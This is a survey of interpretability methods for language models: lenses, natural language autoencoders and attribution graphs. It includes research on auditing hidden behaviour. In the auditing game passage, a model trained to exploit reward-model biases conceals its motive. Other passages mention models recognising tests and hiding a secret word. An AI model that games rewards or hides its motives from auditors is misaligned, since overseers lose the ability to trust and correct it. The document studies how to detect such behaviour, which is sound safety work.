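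Labelling each unit is also different from explaining a whole model. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 7.8% of the activations they studied and set the rest to zero, which increased the model's error by only 2.9%. Their model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many specialised groups of units. inneratom-ai (2026) points out in the LessWrong post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that the test left untouched the one group that processes every token. With that group included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the model's active units, or 12% if all the units are ranked together.

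The post then applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their units for each token, but a larger number of them:

| Family | Sizes, in weights | Units needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

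Nobody can read 286,000 labels to understand one token, even if every label is right. But that count covers everything the model needs to predict ordinary text. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 units for verb agreement alone, so clear units are most useful to someone with a narrow question.

The choice of texts caused the illusion in BERT, and it matters here too. In another LessWrong post, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire's conclusions rest on. The author proposes testing the descriptions on gibberish, attempts to override a model's safety training, and prompts with new patterns that the model must learn on the spot. The author also suggests that any explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

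In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single units to detect harmful text, choosing each unit by its examples, automatic description and effects on the output. These units generally did better than a search for keywords or similar texts, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Units also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had added to a model. A tool can offer pages about units for any open model without first building an autoencoder.

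## Reading hidden representations out as words

A feature page explains one feature with evidence from many texts. Someone puzzled by a particular answer instead needs to know what the network represents at one position in one text. Two kinds of tool describe this in words. A lens is a fixed calculation that turns a hidden representation into a ranked list of tokens, while a natural language autoencoder describes the representation in a few short paragraphs of English. With either tool, users don't have to compare examples, but the words it produces can be false.

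### The logit lens and why it fails in early layers

The logit lens applies a language model's output step, which scores every token, to the residual stream of an earlier layer, as if the layers in between did not exist:

logit lens = softmax(*W_U* · norm(*h*))

Here *h* is the residual stream at one layer and position, and norm rescales it to a standard size. *W_U* is the matrix the model uses to score tokens, with one row per token, and the softmax turns the scores into percentages. The method needs no training. It is possible because an early vector in the stream has as many components as the final one. The philosophy student who found "steward" in the intermediate layers of a language model was looking at this kind of readout.

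The logit lens works best in late layers, where the remaining layers add little. In early layers, the model may store a concept in a different direction from the one the output step uses. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites evidence that hidden representations drift further apart as more layers separate them. As a result, the logit lens is unreliable in early layers and favours some tokens over others. It fails completely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

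*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) dates the logit lens to 2020 and its best-known successor, the tuned lens, to 2023. The tuned lens corrects the drift by learning a separate conversion for each layer, trained to match the model's final output. This training can hide the model's intermediate steps. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a middle layer may represent "spider", but the conversion scores better in training if it produces "8".

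### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a lens that replaces the later layers with their average effect. Preparing it for one layer takes four steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt and choose a position in the text.
2. Calculate how fast each component of the final residual stream, at that position and at all later ones, would change if each component of the earlier vector rose slightly. These rates form a matrix called the Jacobian.
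3. Repeat this for other positions and for 1,000 prompts.
4. Average the results into a single matrix *J*.

The readout then uses the same output step as before:

Jacobian lens = softmax(*W_U* · norm(*Jh*))

Averaging separates what a representation generally makes the model more likely to say from how the model uses it in one context. Suppose that raising the first component of *h* raises the second component of the final vector at a rate of 1.5 on one prompt and 0.5 on another. The average is 1, so the effect stays in *J*. If the rates were 2 and −2, they would cancel. The average includes later positions because a model may represent a word several tokens before using it.

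A model with two components and two tokens is enough to show the difference between the lenses. Let *h* be (1, 0), and let *J* swap the two components. The row of *W_U* for "rabbit" is (0, 2), and the row for "the" is (2, 0). Without the rescaling step, the results are:

| | Vector at the output step | Score for "the" | Score for "rabbit" | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | "the", 88% |
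| Jacobian lens | (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | "rabbit", 88% |

The percentage is *e*² / (*e*² + 1), or 7.39 / 8.39. The two lenses would be identical if *J* left every vector unchanged, and they are nearly identical in the last few layers of real models.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026), written at Anthropic's invitation, explains why derivatives work better here than the tuned lens's training. The tuned lens learns what a representation is usually associated with at the final layer, including results that later layers have yet to compute. A derivative measures the effect of a change too small to set off those later calculations, so the readout stays closer to what the layer contains now.

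#### The interface

Gurnee and colleagues illustrate their interface with a prompt that asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply." The main display is a table showing the top-ranked token for each position and layer. Selecting a position shows its ranked lists for all layers, and selecting a layer shows its lists for all positions.

Users can also pin a token to follow it even if it never ranks first. A heatmap then shows the token's rank in every cell, and line charts show how the rank changes across layers and positions.

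The model's answer only counts to five. The pinned tokens "halfway" and "done" track its progress, although neither word appears in the prompt or the answer. Words related to the second instruction, such as "thoughts", rank near the top until the last few layers, where the readout switches to the next token of the answer.

Rank curves can also show the order of steps in a calculation. When Claude Opus 4.5 processed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", 21 reached the top rank first. The next result, 42, reached it about 8% of the model's depth later, and the answer, 49, reached it only in the final layers. A user has to think of 21 and 42 before pinning them, so pinning is better for checking an idea than for finding one. Someone who tries enough words will also probably find one whose curve seems meaningful.

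Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens* offers a public version for an open Qwen model, using the question about the spider's legs as an introduction.

#### Swapping one word for another

The lens also gives each token a direction in each layer, so researchers can test a readout by editing the representation. Suppose the direction for "spider" is (1, 0, 0) and the direction for "ant" is (0, 1, 0). A representation of (5, 1, 7) then contains 5 of "spider" and 1 of "ant". Swapping these two amounts gives (1, 5, 7) and leaves the rest unchanged. When Gurnee and colleagues did this in Sonnet 4.5 for the prompt about the animal that spins webs, the top answer changed from 8 to 6.

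They repeated the test on 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model uses the animal to find the number. If the direction for "spider" already contained some of the answer "8", both swaps should work at the same depth.

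Swaps can also change a model's plan. After "The soldier marched into the night," the model ended the next line with "the coming fight", and the lens already showed "fight" at the start of that line. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended with "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, so the representation had influenced more than the final word.

### What a lens can miss

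Each entry in the Jacobian lens's list is a single token from the vocabulary, but a name, a relationship or a number may need several. Gurnee and colleagues are exploring extensions for longer phrases. The readouts are also noisy in roughly the first third of the model, and the researchers can't tell whether those layers lack content that could be put into words or whether the lens fails to find it.

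Even in the middle layers, the model can have information that the lens doesn't show as words. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a text whose lines all have about the same length, so it must keep track of how many characters fit on a line. During this task, the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked the model for the line length instead, numbers appeared at 20 positions in one passage. An auditor who took the first readout as complete would wrongly conclude that the model wasn't counting.

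A readout can also include a word that the model isn't using for its current task. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" ranked highly whatever the researchers asked it to do. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's hidden representations. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Researchers therefore need an intervention like this swap to find out whether a word in the readout affects a particular answer.

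The lens directions active at one time, typically about 25, account for no more than 10% of the variance in the activations, but they matter more than this share suggests. The researchers split the representations of various concepts into two parts, one made up of lens directions, which held 6% to 7% of the variance, and one containing the rest. They scaled both parts to the same strength and used each to replace the item that the model had chosen from a category, such as a sport. The replacement appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials when they used the lens part and in 5% when they used the rest. The list seems to contain much of what the model can report, but it covers only a small part of what the model represents.

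#### Tests on other models

Nanda and two students rebuilt the lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and confirmed the main findings but not all the details. Readouts of concepts in other languages worked, but the poetry and arithmetic tests failed, possibly because the researchers made errors or because the model is less capable. On questions with an intermediate step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the step. Nanda suspects their questions were too easy and relied on pairs such as France and Paris, whose representations are closely related.

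The replication also showed that 25 prompts of 128 tokens are enough for the lens to work, and Gurnee and colleagues' own tests indicate that ten are almost as good as 1,000. Nanda expects the lens to miss important things and raise false alarms. He recommends it for finding possible explanations of odd behaviour, but considers it less useful for confirming them.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post by a self-described beginner, reports less favourable results for the Jacobian lens. The logit lens beat it in all 11 layers tested in the smallest GPT-2 model and in 22 of 23 in the next size up. However, the test scored how well each lens predicted the coming tokens, which is a poor measure of whether it reveals intermediate steps. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. The post's more useful finding is that a lens can score well by ranking commas and other common tokens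 highly. One variant that seemed to win ranked only nine different tokens first across 60 prompts, all of them filler.

Gurnee and colleagues find the logit lens useful in practice and rate it above the tuned lens. A designer who can't prepare a Jacobian lens can still offer the simpler logit lens, as long as the tool warns users about the early layers.

### Descriptions in sentences

A list with "Russian", "user" and "vodka" near the top doesn't show how the three are related, but a sentence could, for example by stating that the user is probably a native Russian speaker. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) presents a method for generating such sentences. Like a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) rewrites a representation and then tries to rebuild the original, but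 it uses English text instead of a list of features.

It consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

- The verbaliser receives one activation vector in place of a token's vector and generates a description.
- The reconstructor receives only the description and produces a vector, which should match the original.

Starting the training with unmodified copies gave unstable results, because the verbaliser had never received an activation vector as input. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. After that, they trained the copies only on reconstruction, apart from a penalty that kept the wording close to what the verbaliser had learned from the summaries.

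The reconstructor learns by ordinary training, but the verbaliser can't, because no gradient passes through a choice of words. The verbaliser instead uses reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with higher rewards more likely. If three descriptions of the same activation lead to squared errors of 2, 4 and 6, the first gets the highest reward, so training makes descriptions like it more common.

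The quality measure is the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − error of the reconstructions / error from always guessing the average activation

If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstructions give an error of 3, the score is 0.7. The NLAs scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial training on summaries, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8.

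#### From a description to a test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and asked for a rhyming couplet. The descriptions of the model's activation at the end of that line already mentioned "rabbit", the word that would end the next line. To test this, the researchers edited a description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into vectors, then added the difference between them to the model's activation. When the added difference was strong enough, the rhyme changed about half the time, though some of the new lines were clumsy.

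The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the change may simply have made that word more likely. To avoid this problem, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they gave the model a hidden instruction that even numbers would earn a reward. The model gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers more often, even though the edit mentioned no number.

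Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that this links the representation to the choice but question what it represents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call it the model's belief about the reward, but it could equally be a record of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output. Either would respond to the edit in the same way.

Descriptions have been most useful when nobody knew what to look for. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. In one such conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began, even before the user mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. The explanation did not depend on the descriptions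 being right, because the training data confirmed it.

#### The auditing game

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) summarises a test of whether descriptions help to uncover a hidden motive. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, programs that score answers during training. For instance, the model put chocolate into recipes and concealed the reason. The auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to discover that a single motive explained the model's many odd habits.

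Agents that had an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts. Agents without an NLA succeeded in less than 3%, even with other tools for looking inside the model. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and found descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias.

The improvement was large, but at least 85% of the audits still failed. NLAs also barely helped the agents find more of the individual habits. When the agents had access to the documents that had taught the model about these biases, text search worked well and the NLA added nothing. The result also depended on the layer. NLAs for a later layer produced text about specific biases but not about the idea of reward-model bias that connected them.

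#### Invented details and cost

The descriptions often contain details that aren't in the text. One description of the carrot couplet quoted "Wearing my white jacket", a phrase that wasn't in the text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, gives figures from Anthropic's research on how often the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about ordinary text were right. Claims about the general theme were right 64% of the time, claims about particular people or things 28%, and claims about other details 24%.

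Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for themes in the descriptions and trust a claim more if it recurs at neighbouring tokens. They found that recurring claims were more often true, but they could check only claims about the input text. A user can check whether the prompt mentions a white jacket, but cannot use the prompt to check a claim that the model suspects a trick.

An NLA also generates hundreds of tokens for each activation. At 300 tokens per description, covering a 2,000-token transcript would produce 600,000 tokens, far more than anyone would read. Training also takes a lot of compute, since it requires reinforcement learning with two copies of the model.

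Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried describing the average of many activations. This helped when the relevant information was present throughout a passage, as when a model had invented a record and was writing about it. It hurt when the information was concentrated at a few tokens, as with a secret word that a model had learned to conceal. A tool that uses averages to save money will therefore miss more of the information that is concentrated at a few tokens.

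### Does a good reconstruction make a description true?

If the verbaliser always wrote "cat" for dogs and "dog" for cats, and the reconstructor had learned to reverse the swap, it would recover every activation as accurately as before, but a reader would be wrong each time. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that any consistent relabelling of the descriptions leaves every reconstruction score unchanged if the reconstructor undoes it, so no such score can guarantee what a reader will learn.

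Šekrst and Geld reach a similar conclusion by distinguishing identification from explanation. A passport number identifies one person without revealing anything about their character. Similarly, a description may contain enough information to pick out an activation but be wrong about what it does.

These arguments show that this can happen, but not how often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a private code by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstructions from the altered descriptions were only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. Denamganaï found signs of private conventions in one of two NLAs for open models.

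#### An autoencoder that started with false statements

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a direct test of whether training corrects false descriptions. The researchers trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, one starting from ordinary summaries and the other from deliberately false ones. A judge model then scored the claims in the NLAs' descriptions against the text.

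| | Starting from ordinary summaries | Starting from false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two versions' reconstructions were about equally good, although one version made ten times as many plausible claims as the other. Reinforcement learning even lowered the share of plausible claims in the ordinary version. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 was much more accurate than either, but it explained less of the variance (0.61).

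One likely reason is that a description can contain a little useful truth among many errors. Even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA that started from only the final paragraph of each summary, which concerns the last token, still explained 0.67 of the variance.

Training did remove some errors. When the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, the sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. It took up space without helping to distinguish one activation from another. A false claim can remain if it varies with the activation in a way the reconstructor can use.

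Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested the claims in a description by changing one at a time. If replacing a mirror in the description with another object doesn't affect the reconstruction, the reconstruction didn't depend on the mirror. For a published NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims made a noticeable difference. Dingeto treats this figure as a lower bound because the method misses many claims that matter. Paraphrasing the descriptions left the reconstructions largely intact, while hiding the content words ruined them, which suggests that the reconstructions depend more on a description's gist than on its specifics.

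#### Telling a true account from a false one

A user may still learn something from a description that contains errors. To measure how much, Denamganaï wrote a short true account of each of about 190 conversations, along with rival accounts that changed one or two claims. A judge model ranked the accounts using different kinds of evidence. The score is the improvement over mismatched evidence, as a share of the largest improvement possible. For example, if mismatched descriptions gave a result of 0.40 and the right ones 0.46, the gain would be 0.06 out of a possible 0.60, or 10%.

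With NLA descriptions, the judge gained 12% for a Qwen model and about 25% for a Gemma model. It gained at most 7% with lists from the logit lens, and 92% to 100% with the conversation itself. Judges could often match a description to its conversation, so the descriptions did contain information about their subject, but they had little of the detail needed to reject a close but false alternative.

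People can tell what a conversation was about by reading it. The main promise of an NLA is to reveal something that the text doesn't. Denamganaï therefore also tested whether an NLA's descriptions would reveal that a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, and ran the model again without the hint to determine whether it had. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, could detect the hint's effect, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

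Bazzani and Mossing provide the best evidence that descriptions can reveal more than the model reports. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. The model received either the text or NLA descriptions of four to eight of its own activations on that text. It answered more accurately with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 ways they phrased the questions. This suggests that its activations contained information that it didn't use when asked directly, although the verbaliser may have drawn some of the conclusions itself. The much more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone.

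More training doesn't necessarily make descriptions more useful for audits. Scores on every test in the study improved during the first 100 of 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but scores fell for identifying a book's period and for naming the method behind a mathematical answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training replaces information useful to an auditor with information more useful for rebuilding the vector.

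They also added a short final training stage in which a judge model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. This made the claims substantially more accurate, but using the judge throughout training made the descriptions vague. The judge could check only claims about the text, so the gain may not extend to claims about the model's reasoning.

Auditors care most about those claims. In 26% of cases on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of programming problems, NLA descriptions suggested that Claude recognised it was being tested. Anthropic reports a rate below 1% for real conversations. The rate also fell when researchers made test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that a representation of how artificial a prompt looks would change in the same way, even if Claude had no belief about being tested. The rate is therefore more useful for comparing sets of prompts than for establishing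 what a model believed in a particular conversation.

### Words against examples

In 2018, Olah and colleagues objected that describing hidden representations in words loses detail and fails for concepts without a name. Methods for reading them out as words have become much more capable since then, but both objections remain.

How much detail a lens loses depends partly on which words have their own token. Nanda and his students noticed this in Qwen, whose vocabulary includes Chinese tokens for whole phrases. Tokens meaning "what does it mean" ranked highly at ambiguous points, such as the line break after "the drummer boy marched in line," where an apparently ordinary sentence turned out to be verse. When the students suppressed the directions for these tokens, the model more often missed the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat."

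These early results, from hand-picked prompts, suggest that the model represents something like the need to identify the kind of text it is processing. This can be described in English, but probably not with a single token, so a lens for a model with a mainly English vocabulary might show only loosely related words, or nothing recognisable.

An NLA can describe a hidden representation in a whole sentence rather than a single token, but the description still loses detail. This loss is harder to notice than the blur in a picture, because the description often fills the gap with invented details, such as a false quotation, that look as precise as real ones.

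Sentences also don't solve the problem of concepts without names. The verbaliser starts from summaries in ordinary English, and the penalty keeps its output close to that style. If a model represented a pattern that no person had noticed, the description would have to approximate it in familiar terms, and the user couldn't tell the approximation from an exact account. Relaxing the penalty might allow new expressions, but people would have to learn what they meant.

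Real passages that activate a feature show users what the network responded to, without an invented description. A hundred such passages can also preserve distinctions that a label omits. However, a person can still draw the wrong conclusion from them, as with the BERT unit that had different patterns in different datasets.

Words describe a feature better than examples do when it is hard to see what the examples have in common. For instance, "the sum ends in 5" fully describes a feature that is hard to recognize from a list of additions. Olah and colleagues were writing about an image network, where much of what matters is visual. In a language model, many features concern grammar, topics or arithmetic, for which people already have precise terms.

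The two kinds of evidence also have different weaknesses, which is a reason to show them together. If a description suggests that a model represents the writer of a prompt as a Russian speaker, a tool can show the features active at that token, with their examples, and let the user swap the language to see whether the answer changes. The description gives the user a hypothesis that would be hard to form from thousands of active features, and the examples and the intervention can show that it is wrong.

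## Diagrams of how features combine to produce an output

An attribution graph is a diagram of the features that are active on one prompt, with arrows for their direct effects on each other and on the output. It shows how one representation leads to the next, while feature pages and readouts in words suggest only what a network represents at one point. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the version used in the main public viewers.

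### Circuits in image networks

A diagram of an image classifier can use single units as nodes and the network's weights as arrows. Suppose a dog-head unit adds up 0.8 × ear unit, 0.6 × snout unit and −0.5 × wheel unit. Three arrows labelled with these weights describe the unit's inputs in every photograph, because the weights stay the same. Ameisen and colleagues credit earlier researchers with finding circuits of this kind in image networks. A circuit is a group of connected parts that perform a task together, and the parts here were units that seemed to represent visual concepts.

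This approach is harder to use on a language model. If two units each have several meanings, an arrow between them could stand for many things. Attention weights also depend on the text, so the connection between units at different positions changes from prompt to prompt. Ameisen and colleagues therefore use learned features instead of units and draw a new diagram for each prompt.

### A stand-in for the MLP layers

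A sparse autoencoder separates a representation into features, but it does not break down the calculation that produces the next representation. The features before an MLP layer still connect to the features after it through all of the layer's units. A transcoder is a second network that imitates the layer by predicting its output from its input, using a large set of features, most of which are inactive at any one time.

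In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP output of that layer and every later one:

- features at layer *l*: *f_l* = *E_l* *x_l*, with values below a threshold replaced by zero
- predicted MLP output at layer *m*: the sum of *D_lm* *f_l* over all layers *l* up to *m*

Here *x_l* is the residual stream, *E_l* determines what the features respond to, and *D_lm* determines what they add at layer *m*. Training penalises both inaccurate predictions and active features, as it does for a sparse autoencoder. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token. The largest for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active per token.

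Letting a feature write to many layers, as a cross-layer transcoder does, makes the diagrams shorter. Several layers in a row often strengthen the same information, and separate transcoders for each layer give every repetition its own feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features in layer 1. The shorter path is easier to read, but it cannot show Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other over several layers, as they did in the longer graph. That interaction may be a real part of the model's computation.

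When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers of the 18-layer model with its largest transcoder, the result chose the same next token as the original in about half of the test cases. They had left out tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence, so easy cases did not inflate the score. Even so, a model that disagrees with the original half the time cannot stand in for it. To trace a particular prompt, the researchers make two corrections:

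1. They add the transcoder's errors back in. If an MLP layer's output on this prompt is (3, 1) and the transcoder predicts (2.5, 1), the missing (0.5, 0) becomes a constant.
2. They freeze attention, reusing the attention weights that the original model calculated for this prompt. They also freeze the factors that rescale the residual stream.

The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original, but this isn't evidence that its features are right. Even if the transcoder predicted nothing, the errors would make up the whole difference and the output would still match.

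### What an arrow means

The graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the most likely next tokens. A feature that is active at three positions has three nodes. Since attention is frozen, everything between one feature and the next is multiplication and addition, so each arrow has a simple weight:

arrow = activation of the source × connection weight

The connection weight is the amount that a source activation of 1 would add to the target. Suppose a feature has two sources with activations of 2 and 1, and the connection weights are 0.5 and −0.3. The arrows then have values of 2 × 0.5 = 1 and 1 × −0.3 = −0.3, so the feature receives 0.7. If its threshold is 0.4, the input exceeds it, so the feature's activation is also 0.7 and the two arrows account for all of it.

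The arrows explain the feature's activation on this prompt but don't show how close it is to the threshold, which limits what a user can predict from them. If the first source fell from 2 to 1, the total would be 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, which is below the threshold, and the feature would switch off.

### Pruning the graph

A prompt of 20 tokens with 100 active features per token has 2,000 feature nodes and could have almost 2 million arrows between them. To choose what to display, the program estimates each node's influence on the output through all paths. It ignores the signs of the arrows' weights and converts the weights of the arrows entering each node to shares that add up to 100%. Suppose the output receives arrows with weights of 3 from A and −1 from B, which become shares of 75% and 25%. If C supplies 40% of A's input and all of B's, C's influence on the output is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 1 =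 0.55.

The program then keeps just enough of the most influential nodes to account for a chosen share of the total influence, 80% by default. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the arrows, and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. Ameisen and colleagues give figures for one prompt at several settings. The completeness score is the share of input to the important nodes that comes from nodes still in the graph, rather than from errors or deleted nodes.

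| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Many graphs still have hundreds of nodes after pruning, since a tenth of 2,000 is 200. Several similar features often carry out the same step, and other nodes are necessary but uninteresting, such as those that detect that the prompt is a maths problem. Stricter pruning would make the graph readable at a glance, but it would leave 42% of the important input unexplained, as the last row of the table shows.

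### Following an acronym through the graph

Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model continues with "DAG", which it produces as a single token. The organisation is fictional, so the model has to work out the letters. To see how it does this, a user can open the graph in a viewer. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe one with four panes:

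- the whole graph
- the nodes that most affect the selected node, and those it most affects
- a feature page for the selected feature
- a smaller diagram that the user assembles from selected nodes

The user starts at the output "DAG" and looks at its strongest inputs, which include features that promote "DAG". Selecting one shows its own inputs, and a few steps back the user reaches features active on the words of the organisation's name. At every step, the user has to read the examples, decide what the feature stands for, and choose whether to add it to the smaller diagram.

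Three of the features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. All three have the same effect on the acronym because the word starts with D, so the user can group them into a supernode, a box that stands for several nodes. The features in a box should push later nodes in the same direction, or their effects will cancel out in the arrow from the box.

The finished diagram has three main paths. Features for "Digital" lead to features that promote tokens with D as the first letter, "Analytics" leads to A as the second, and "Group" leads to G as the third. All three paths lead to the features for "DAG". Other boxes represent that the text is in the middle of an acronym and that the N is already there. The word "National" has hardly any influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects which tokens the attention heads attend to, which the graph doesn't show.

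### Testing the account

To check such a diagram, researchers change features in the original model and see whether the effects match the arrows. They often reverse an activation, for example from 5 to −5, because setting it to zero has too little effect. In the acronym example, suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features for tokens that start with DA, as the diagram predicts. Suppressing the feature for A in second place barely affected the output until the researchers multiplied its activation by −5.

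Ameisen and colleagues point out that a single arrow will almost always pass this test because, with attention frozen, the change in the next feature follows from the same arithmetic that produced the arrow. Checking whether the effect carries on to later features and the output is more informative. For each box, they also chose the range of layers where the intervention affected the output most, so the reported effects are probably larger than a fixed range would have given.

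The graph for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows several parallel paths. One uses only the final digits. Features for 6 and 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the sum at roughly 92. The features for 95 combine the two results.

When the researchers suppressed the features for a final digit of 6, the whole final-digit path weakened, but the estimate of the size stayed mostly intact. The model then gave 98 with high confidence instead of 95. The sum 9 + 9 also ends in 8, so it was as if the model had used the 9 twice. But if the model reused the remaining digit, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, and it gave 91. The experiment therefore supports the separation between the two paths, but not the idea that the model gets the wrong digit by using the remaining one twice.

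The researchers also mislabelled some of these features when they relied on text examples alone. They thought the feature for the pair 6 and 9 represented sums ending in 5, because such sums often followed it in the examples. Operand plots showed the correct label, but most topics have no equivalent plot, so similar mistakes in other graphs could easily go unnoticed.

### Public viewers

On 29 May 2025, Anthropic open-sourced the method. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), users can generate graphs for open models, annotate and share them, and test hypotheses by changing features. The software can handle models with up to 14 billion weights. Neuronpedia hosts a browser version that produces a graph a few seconds after the user enters a prompt. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, reported that users had created almost 5,000 graphs by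 mid-June.

Labels in a crowded graph must be short, and many late-layer features are easier to describe by the token they predict than by the text they respond to. Neuronpedia's older labelling method described one such feature as "citation numbers". The new method also gives the labelling model the tokens that come next in the examples. For this feature, those tokens were all the digit 8, so the label became "say 8". In August, Lin (2025) announced in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* that users could also perform interventions in the browser.

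Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors describe the first replications in a joint report by five organisations. The graphs were generally sensible but had missing pieces and components nobody could interpret. Because the replications used small models, the behaviour they explained was often less interesting than in Haiku. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* covers one such case, in which GPT-2 judges whether one number is greater than another. Training a cross-layer transcoder is still a large part of the work. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that it takes about 210 hours on a high-end graphics processor for a model with 2 billion weights and 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a software library for training these transcoders.

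A preliminary example from Anthropic shows what a user might learn from a single graph. When instructed to be a preschool student, Claude 3.5 Haiku replied that it didn't know the square root of 27, although it gives the correct answer without that instruction. The graph contains a path from "preschool student" through features for young children and for speaking as a child to features for not knowing an answer. A feature for hard problems feeds into the same path. It is inactive for the square root of 25, which the model answers even as a preschooler, and strengthening it on that question made the model more likely to refuse to answer.

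### Steps that the graph skips

When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after another "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph has a strong arrow from the first "Sally" to the output. The arrow doesn't show why the model attended to that word. The same is true of the line from "Harry" to "Potter" in an attention diagram. Ameisen and colleagues found this problem again with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

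To fill this gap, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use the method mentioned earlier for splitting an attention score into pairs of features. Each pair contributes

activation at the first position × activation at the second position × a fixed weight

If the activations are 2 and 3 and the weight is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. The tool lists the largest contributions and records which heads are responsible for each arrow in the graph.

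In the first example, some attention heads mark "Sally" as an aunt's name when the model first reads it. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names of aunts or uncles. When the researchers removed that marking from the attention calculation, the model predicted typical names for an aunt instead of "Sally". In the multiple-choice example, the model attended to "1945" because of features there that represent a correct answer. Adding those features to a wrong option could change the model's choice.

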